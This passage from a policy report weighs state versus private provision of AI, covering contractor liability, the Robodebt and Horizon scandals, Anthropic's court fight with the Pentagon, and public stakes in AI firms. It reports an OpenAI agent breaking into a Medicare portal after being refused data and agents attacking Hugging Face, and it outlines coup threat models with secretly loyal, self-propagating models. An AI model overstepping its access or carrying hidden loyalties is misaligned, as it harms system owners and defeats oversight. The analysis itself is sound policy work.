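| The company skipped a check that the agency required | Open to a lawsuit | Probably immune, since the Act excludes contractors' negligence |
| Agency staff broke a binding rule to review each case | Probably protected if it did as it was told | Open to a lawsuit |
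| The contract left the checks to the company | Open to a lawsuit | Probably immune |

If the agency ordered cut-offs without human review, a person who lost their home might be unable to recover damages from either the government or the company. The government is immune, and the company can say it only carried out the agency's decision.

Two rulings in 2026 narrowed this gap. In February, the Supreme Court decided a case about a private immigration detention centre. The National Law Review's *Implications of Recent and Upcoming Supreme Court Decisions for Government Contractors* (2026) explains that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, so a contractor may have to go through a trial before it can appeal. Even a contractor that eventually wins might have to disclose its records first.

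The second case began in 2016, when an Afghan employee of a subcontractor blew himself up on an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people and badly injuring Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*). The Army had required the main contractor, Fluor, to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave this man unsupervised for an hour or let him get the tools to build a bomb. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Government-Contractor Defense*, the Army found Fluor primarily responsible, but the federal government sided with Fluor in court.

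In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), the US Supreme Court voted six to three to let the soldier's suit continue. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend 'Battlefield Preemption' Defense* summarises the rule as protecting a contractor only where it carried out a government decision. Fluor can still argue that it had the Army's tacit approval. The three dissenters thought a jury should not second-guess security decisions in a war zone. However, a suit against Fluor was Hencely's only possible claim, because the law bars soldiers from suing the government for injuries connected with their service.

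An AI company might find the *Boyle* defence hard to use. A ministry can approve a drawing of a hatch, but AI safety is too vague to specify easily in a contract, so the supplier should also find it difficult to blame the customer.

### Robodebt

Britain and Australia let people sue the state much more freely than the United States does, but Australia's Robodebt scheme still lasted for years. From 2015 its welfare agency compared benefit records with tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The agency demanded repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, but an AI system could make the same mistake and explain it less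 clearly.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the law. Newspapers reported complaints about it in late 2016. A tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017, but the agency did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished. The agency kept using the method. When a woman took a test case to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled her debt before the court could rule. It conceded a second case that November. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

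Voters re-elected the government responsible for the scheme in May 2019, when the complaints were well known, and voted it out in 2022. The new government appointed a royal commission, which condemned the scheme in 2023. An official investigation later found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had left. Taxpayers funded the refunds and two rounds of compensation, of A$112 million and A$475 million.

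### Horizon

The British government owns the Post Office but runs it as a separate company. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in Horizon made some branches appear short of money. The Post Office made the self-employed people who ran these branches pay the difference, and it prosecuted about 700 of them itself.

English courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it did not, and most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records. In 2013 a lawyer warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known faults. The people convicted did not learn of this warning until 2020.

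The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported the first complaints in 2009. A group of 555 branch operators sued and won in the High Court in 2019, but legal costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement. In January 2024 a television drama caused so much public anger that the government promised within days to overturn the remaining convictions, and Parliament did so in May. Taxpayers have since paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu accepted a moral duty to contribute but had paid nothing by the end of 2025.

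The government owned the Post Office, so ministers could have intervened at any time, but for years they treated the dispute as a matter for the company. Ministers could make the same excuse about a state-owned AI company.

### The OpenAI agent and Medicare

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency early on 19 June, local time, and then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It ran commands on the server without a password, read some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal refused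 it information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review prompted by its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The company said it had needed the time for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agency found the email the next day but did not tell the prime minister's office until 19 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September.

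OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. Sam Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

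The government was not fully open either. On 23 November, it released almost 100 pages of emails and messages after a senator requested them. They showed that Services Australia's head of information security had wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that public auditors had already found the agency unprepared for a major cyber incident. The agency also ran Robodebt, under an earlier name.

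Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says*). By November that looked unlikely. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' news digest *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Computer-crime laws generally target people who knowingly break in, and that knowledge is hard to prove when an AI agent does something its developer did not intend.

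On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, though it has not published the full report. It plans a regulator with powers to impose significant penalties, and will consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Companies would also have to report breaches, a requirement OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government will introduce the legislation in 2027.

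| | Robodebt | Horizon | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Government agency | State-owned company, private supplier | Private company |
| Time until the public learned | Over a year | About 10 years | 97 days |
| Time until a court ruling or clear admission | Over four years | About 20 years | 97 days |
| Remedy | Refunds and compensation | Overturned convictions and compensation | An apology and promises of new safeguards |
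| Who paid | Taxpayers | Mostly taxpayers | OpenAI for its own review, taxpayers for the government's response |

OpenAI's case came to light fastest, but the company also had the least to lose by admitting what had happened. Nobody had been wrongly convicted or billed, so it faced no mass compensation claims, and the Hugging Face attack had already made its agents front-page news. The Post Office and the welfare agency would have had to admit taking money from thousands of people, and a company in that position might have kept quiet for just as long.

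The comparison is fairer on who paid compensation. The two public bodies could use taxpayers' money to pay amounts that might have bankrupted a small company. This was good for the victims, but it meant the officials responsible bore almost none of the cost.

### Would liability drive AI companies to the state?

Palantir's Alex Karp has predicted nationalisation for two reasons, one political and the other about liability. In June he expected full nationalisation to become the American left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). By September he was arguing that if the companies stayed private, "every single one of my clients is going to sue" (NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* gives the fullest account).

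Palantir CEO Alex Karp said his clients complain that closed models absorb their data and business ideas, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability*. Palantir promotes open models as the answer, so Karp has a commercial reason to stress this complaint. He also spoke of technology that could destroy a tenth of the world, damage no company could pay for.

Companies seem able to survive the first kind. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books. It filed to sell shares to the public within two months of an interview in which Karp doubted that a company with unlimited liability would get as far as filing the documents. Its valuation was about a thousand times the settlement.

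Nationalisation would not remove copyright and patent claims, because federal law lets owners seek compensation from the government, though not an order to stop the use. The same law already protects contractors who use copyrighted or patented material for the government with its consent, so a company can get this protection for its government work without being nationalised.

Catastrophic liability is a better reason to turn to the state, but shareholders can normally lose only what their shares are worth, so they would gain little by handing the company over in advance. Karp himself said that giving the government half of the business would make its value collapse.

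A company afraid of lawsuits would more likely ask for a liability shield than for nationalisation, because a shield lets the owners keep their profits. An opinion article by Donald Kendal in RedState suggests that AI companies may want the liability protection that vaccine makers already have, although he admits there is little evidence of such a plan. The nuclear industry's liability cap is another precedent. Il Foglio notes that neither Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei mentions nationalisation when calling for more government involvement.

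Karp's prediction is more plausible after a disaster than before one. If an AI company owed more than it was worth and hospitals or banks depended on its models, the government might take over the company to keep the models running, much as Japan took control of Tokyo Electric.

Shielding AI companies from lawsuits could leave victims worse off than nationalisation would, depending on what replaced their right to sue. America's main vaccine compensation programme has paid injured people billions of dollars, funded by a small tax on each dose. The separate fund for emergency treatments, including Covid-19 vaccines, has rejected the great majority of the claims it has decided.

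## Who sets the limits on use, and the concentration of power

A supplier can try to prevent harm by prohibiting certain uses of its product. Anthropic placed two such limits on the US military's use of Claude, and the Department of War tried to remove them. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually full public record of a government and an AI company arguing over who decides how the company's AI may be used.

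### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed evidence. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but its contract terms banned use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used its models, and could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

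That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

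The department thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic filed with the court identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use, but an officer planning the next operation could still reasonably have wanted more certainty.

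On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without limits. Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as indispensable to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of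 dollars in 2026.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. The government had first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin found no evidence for this beyond Anthropic's public criticism and its stubbornness over the contract.

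The law in her case, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as applying to covert attacks, not to openly stated contract terms. The department had also skipped steps that the law required. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all ties.

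Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had done so without first giving the company a chance to respond. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation, made under section 4713, by two votes to one on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, thought training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation in the ordinary sense, whatever Anthropic's motive. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions".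 But he thought the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security.

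The majority's reading is natural for the word on its own, but it makes the definition so broad that it covers almost everyone. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's lawyers add that the law could now apply to a software company merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. In practice, excluding a supplier would then depend on the Secretary's own judgement of the danger.

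| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanent injunction | Exclusion in force, request for rehearing pending |

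The two courts interpreted differently worded laws, so both can be right about the law, but they drew different conclusions about the government's motive from much the same facts. Lin stressed that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The D.C. panel replied that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and excluded it only when it rejected an essential contract term. That explains well enough why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth told contractors to end business that had nothing to do with the military, an order the panel was not reviewing.

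The panel was also more willing to excuse procedural failures. The department had not followed the steps that section 4713 requires before an exclusion, but the majority called this harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

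On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary before the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

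The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The exclusion from the department's work still applies, as The National Law Review advises contractors.

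### Who should decide on lawful uses?

The government's best argument is that it is democratically accountable, since voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. People who sympathise with Anthropic's two limits might also dislike the limits another company sets. In 2022 Elon Musk, a private citizen, made a decision about another country's war when he turned down, perhaps for good reasons, a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

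The weakness in the government's argument is that the executive often decides for itself what is "lawful", sometimes in secret. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years before Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled out such a programme at the time, because the government's lawyers believed it was lawful. The American rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", is a Pentagon directive rather than a law, so the department can rewrite it.

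A company's refusal is a check on the state only if the state cannot easily find another supplier. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its work on Project Maven after thousands of employees protested, and other companies continued the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A supplier that the military could not replace would be a much stronger check, but would also have something close to the veto Hegseth complained about.

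Competition between suppliers weakens this check but makes exposure more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the government wants help with an abusive surveillance programme, and that each company it asks independently has a 50% chance of refusing and a 20% chance of revealing the request. A single supplier would block the programme half the time, but five suppliers would all refuse only about 3% of the time. The chance that at least one company reveals the request rises from 20% if the government asks one to 67% if it asks five. Secrecy rules would lower the chance of exposure for classified work. Even so, the dispute over Claude reached the newspapers weeks before the government acted, and Congress, the courts and voters could all respond to it.

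### If the state owned the model

State ownership would give the government control over how a model is used. Officials could change the permitted uses without renegotiating a contract, and Hart and his colleagues would keep foreign policy in public hands for the same reason. But this gives control to the executive rather than to elected government as a whole. Congress would still have to pass a law to forbid the use of AI for mass surveillance, and it could pass the same law for models that companies own.

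Government provision would mostly remove the check that comes from a company's ability to refuse. A department cannot sue the president for punishing its opinions, as Anthropic did. Employees could still object, but they have less protection than a company does. Courts balance their right to speak against the government's interest in running an efficient workplace, and since 2006 the Supreme Court has given no First Amendment protection to what public employees say as part of their official duties. A government engineer who wrote a memo warning that the model was unfit for autonomous weapons might have to rely on whistleblower laws. The government asked Judge Lin to apply the balancing test to Anthropic as a contractor. She thought that the test did not apply, because the government had gone beyond its role as a customer, and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

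State employees can also resign or refuse an unlawful order. This has stopped abuses before, but only because governments needed many people to carry out their orders. A model that replaced most of those people would remove much of this protection, whoever owned the model.

### The danger of a single project

Davidson and Hadshar object to a single national project mainly because it would concentrate power. If several developers have models of similar ability, each can notice when another's claims seem implausible, hire its disillusioned staff and test its systems. A project with no equal could mislead Congress about its abilities, and nobody outside it would have a comparable system to check its claims against.

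Ordinary people might also get less capable AI if the state provided it. Competing companies want customers, so they sell models fairly close to their best. A state project that already had its funding could keep its best model secret for years. Newspapers, opposition parties and courts would then use old models to scrutinise a government that had much better ones.

The third problem is that the project would work closely with the executive, which already commands the army, police and intelligence agencies. A company that wanted to misuse a powerful model would at least have to evade or overcome those institutions.

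A well-designed project could reduce these dangers by giving Congress, the courts and allied governments their own access to the model and a share in decisions about it. Companies have no constitutional duty to share control in this way. But someone would have to design the arrangement before the project became powerful, probably in a hurry. The project would also be difficult to reverse, because recreating rival developers takes years once their staff and chips have moved into one organisation.

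### AI-enabled coups

The most detailed version of this argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power illegally in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The analysis concerns future systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

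Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the term "singular loyalty" for AI trained to obey one person. An army of robots and AI planners with that loyalty to the president would have carried out his orders without delay.

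They also describe secret loyalties, where someone with access to a model's training makes it secretly serve a particular person or group while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the military might install several generations of AI before anyone found out. Their last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people use a model far better than anyone else's to plan and carry out a coup.

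The table illustrates how each risk might arise under either kind of owner.

| Risk | In a company | In a state project | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | A chief executive replaces sceptical staff with obedient AI | A president replaces soldiers and officials | Rules that put the law above any leader's orders |
| Secret loyalty | Engineers corrupt a model that the company sells to the army | Officials corrupt the only model the state uses | Audits by several independent groups, strong security |
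| Exclusive access | Executives keep the best model to themselves | The executive keeps it from Congress and the courts | Access for several independent bodies |

Some of these safeguards conflict with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to write similar rules into government contracts. On Katsas's reading, training a model to refuse in this way would be manipulation, and a Secretary who disliked it could call the supplier a national security risk. The safeguard would be more secure if Congress required it.

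They also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. If a single project develops the country's advanced AI, its armed forces can buy from several providers only by using foreign suppliers. They advise against centralising development until other risks make it necessary.

Nobody has attempted a coup that relies on AI, so the evidence consists of past coups and reasoning about future technology. Plotters may also be unable to control AI reliably enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and a plotter could not count on similar agents to keep a secret. But if researchers achieve alignment in the narrow sense of making AI obey, they will also remove this obstacle to a coup, and it will matter more who gives the orders.

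### Unelected power in companies

The case against a single project looks weaker when the alternative is a few unelected company heads. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Both men set the terms on which hundreds of millions of people can use their companies' AI. If one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, its chief executive, who would have no term limit, might have more practical power than most governments.

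For now, companies face stronger outside limits than a powerful state does. They have no police or army, and they depend on chips, electricity and customers that others can withhold. The US government needed only a letter to take Fable 5 off the market, and no company has comparable power over the government. But a company that is independent of the state has no duty to serve the public beyond what its charter and the law require.

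The market safeguard against company power is to maintain several competing suppliers. Competition authorities can block mergers between leading developers, and government buyers can require systems that work with more than one company's model. A supplier's refusal would then be much less disruptive. Such systems would also have served the Department of War better than labelling Anthropic a risk, though they would have taken longer to build.

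Legal safeguards include publishing the rules a company trains its models to follow, reporting what its best internal models can do, and protecting staff who reveal abuses. Shareholders or legislators could also limit special voting shares. None of these measures alone would stop a determined founder, but they would make his actions harder to hide.

A state developer has no competitors to restrain it unless the law allows them, so it needs stricter legal limits. Congress could forbid specific uses, require a judge's warrant before officials search Americans' data with the model, and make funding expire unless legislators renew it. It could also give its own auditors, the courts and the opposition access to an equally capable model. The reports and board votes that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for safety could also help limit how the model is used, although a president willing to ignore the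 law could bypass them.

### Control over what a model says

A ruler who controls a popular AI model can gain influence without a coup by slanting its answers. Millions of people ask models about politics, history and the news, and a slight slant could go unnoticed for a long time. This concern applies to translation and homework tools as much as to military systems, so security rules will not deal with it.

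States can control a model's answers without owning the model. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot of DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, avoids questions about the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid. It applies only to government purchases, but a developer that wants federal contracts might find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers.

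Company owners have also influenced their models. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change by an employee. Two months later users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers because of a clumsy attempt to avoid stereotypes. People noticed all three faults quickly because they were so obvious.

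A subtler bias would be harder to find, but users of private models can compare several. They would lose this protection if a state model became the only one available, though a public model offered alongside private ones would give them more choice. American courts might not help much against a biased state model. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing a company's speech, but it does not require the government's own speech to be neutral, and judges could decide that a state model's answers are government speech.

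Public broadcasters have faced this problem for a century. A charter and an independent board protect the BBC from direct orders, though ministers still influence its funding. American public broadcasting had a similar buffer, a private corporation that distributed federal money. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for that corporation, after Trump accused the broadcasters of bias. An independent board could protect a public AI model from a minister's direct orders, but not from a legislature that wanted to shut it down.

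Publishing a model's rules would help whether a company or a government owns it. After the May incident, xAI put Grok's standing instructions online, so anyone could see when they changed. But training can also introduce a slant that does not appear in the instructions. Independent researchers can look for such a slant by asking each new version the same political questions and comparing the answers with those of other models. They could test a state model the same way, if the government let them use it and did not control their funding.

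## Forms between full state and full company provision

Most 2026 proposals would transfer some of the seven functions, such as ownership or the release decision, to the state and leave the others with private firms.

### Profit without control, and control without profit

A share in a company normally carries both a claim on its profits and a vote on its decisions. The US government has recently separated the two, taking a claim on profit at the chipmaker Intel and a right of control at US Steel.

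In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money already awarded to the company under two chip programmes. According to Intel, the stake is passive, with no board seat or special information, and the government must vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms. This option discourages a sale without giving officials a vote on it. In exchange for shares, the government also gave up its contractual rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in the resulting profits.

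The investment has done well so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the stake's value at about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. Public stakes can also lose money. The government lost about $10 billion of the nearly $50 billion it put into General Motors during the 2008 financial crisis, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

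Intel's independence is less secure than the terms suggest. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, describes board papers revealed in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and according to the papers, refusal would have consequences. The government had this leverage before it owned any shares, because it controlled the grants. The government also had influence at Nvidia without owning shares. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

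When Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share, a special share that pays no dividend but gives the president a veto over named decisions. According to the local news site PublicSource, these include closing plants, sending jobs abroad, moving the headquarters and cutting promised investment. The president can also appoint one director.

The veto soon proved useful to Trump. US Steel had told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would close in November 2025, but that it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive that the administration would not allow the closure, and the company reversed its decision, according to AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

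A golden share in an AI company could let the government block a foreign sale, the transfer of weights abroad or the release of a model that had failed agreed tests. The state would take over part of the release decision, but funding, training and hosting would stay where they are. The wording would matter, because a clause like the one that kept Granite City open could stop a developer from withdrawing a dangerous model or pausing its training. The government also cannot use a veto to make a company do good alignment research.

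Managers also cannot promise much if someone else can overrule them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* quotes an employment lawyer who worries that US Steel's managers may lack the authority to reach a binding deal with the union. An AI company's promises to customers or outside evaluators could have the same weakness.

### From 5% to 50%

In June 2026 Trump said there was so much money in AI that "pieces could be given to the American public". White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for over a year, according to press reports that Deutscher (2026) summarises in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which could pay dividends to households. Under Altman's version, every leading AI company would give 5%, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants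 all AI companies to give the US government*.

A 5% public stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation, or about $220 for each American, but it would carry few votes. The private owners would still keep 95 cents of every dollar of profit from skipping a precaution, so the stake would hardly change the incentive problem in Hart and colleagues' model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. For Anthropic, a $75 billion gift would be a reasonable price for that insurance if it led the government to drop one expensive law.

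Senator Bernie Sanders wants control as well as money. Under his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would give half of their shares to a public fund. They would also have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, which seems very short for a company like Google. The president would choose the fund's seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, with the Senate's approval. No more than four could come from one party, and one would be an expert in AI safety.

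PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get half the seats on each company's board. With half the votes, its members could block a merger or a new share issue but could not impose a safety policy alone. If the board split evenly over a dangerous training run, the managers might continue it.

It is harder to see how the fund could pay households. It could not sell its shares, and Congress could spend 5% of their market value each year, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders said the money would come from dividends. For a fund worth $7 trillion, 5% is $350 billion a year. The companies would have to pay private shareholders the same amount, since every share gets the same dividend. Anthropic's total dividends would be about $75 billion a year, more than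 twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable yet. Households would therefore get far less than the promised $1,000 at first, unless the commissioners pushed the companies to make money faster. The bill is supposed to reduce that pressure. Sanders also told the AP that the public could not lose money even if the bubble burst (Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026)). This is true of the shares, because taxpayers would pay nothing for them, but any housing or health programme that relied on the dividends could lose funding.

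In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund that it owns, and its board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The state gets nothing from this, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has not decided who will benefit.

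| Arrangement | Public claim on profit | Public right to control |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | 9.9% | Almost none by contract |
| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over named decisions, one director |
| Altman's idea | 5% of each leading company | Unsettled, probably small |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half the votes and board seats |
| Anthropic's own fund | 5%, spent as the company decides | None |

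Trump's officials disagree about whether the government should own shares in AI companies and where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any AI shares into savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "I hope not" when asked in September whether the government should take stakes in the big AI companies, BOL News reported. Michael had spent months trying to remove Anthropic's limits on military use, so he is unlikely to oppose government influence over AI companies in general.

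By December the discussion had turned to Nvidia. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump said on 23 November he would have "loved" to take a stake in the company but was worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. A week later, White House officials said the idea was serious. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has received no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares.

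The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Sanders's bill now has a better chance of a serious hearing. But many Democrats may not want to go as far as he does, and even if they all did, they would be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

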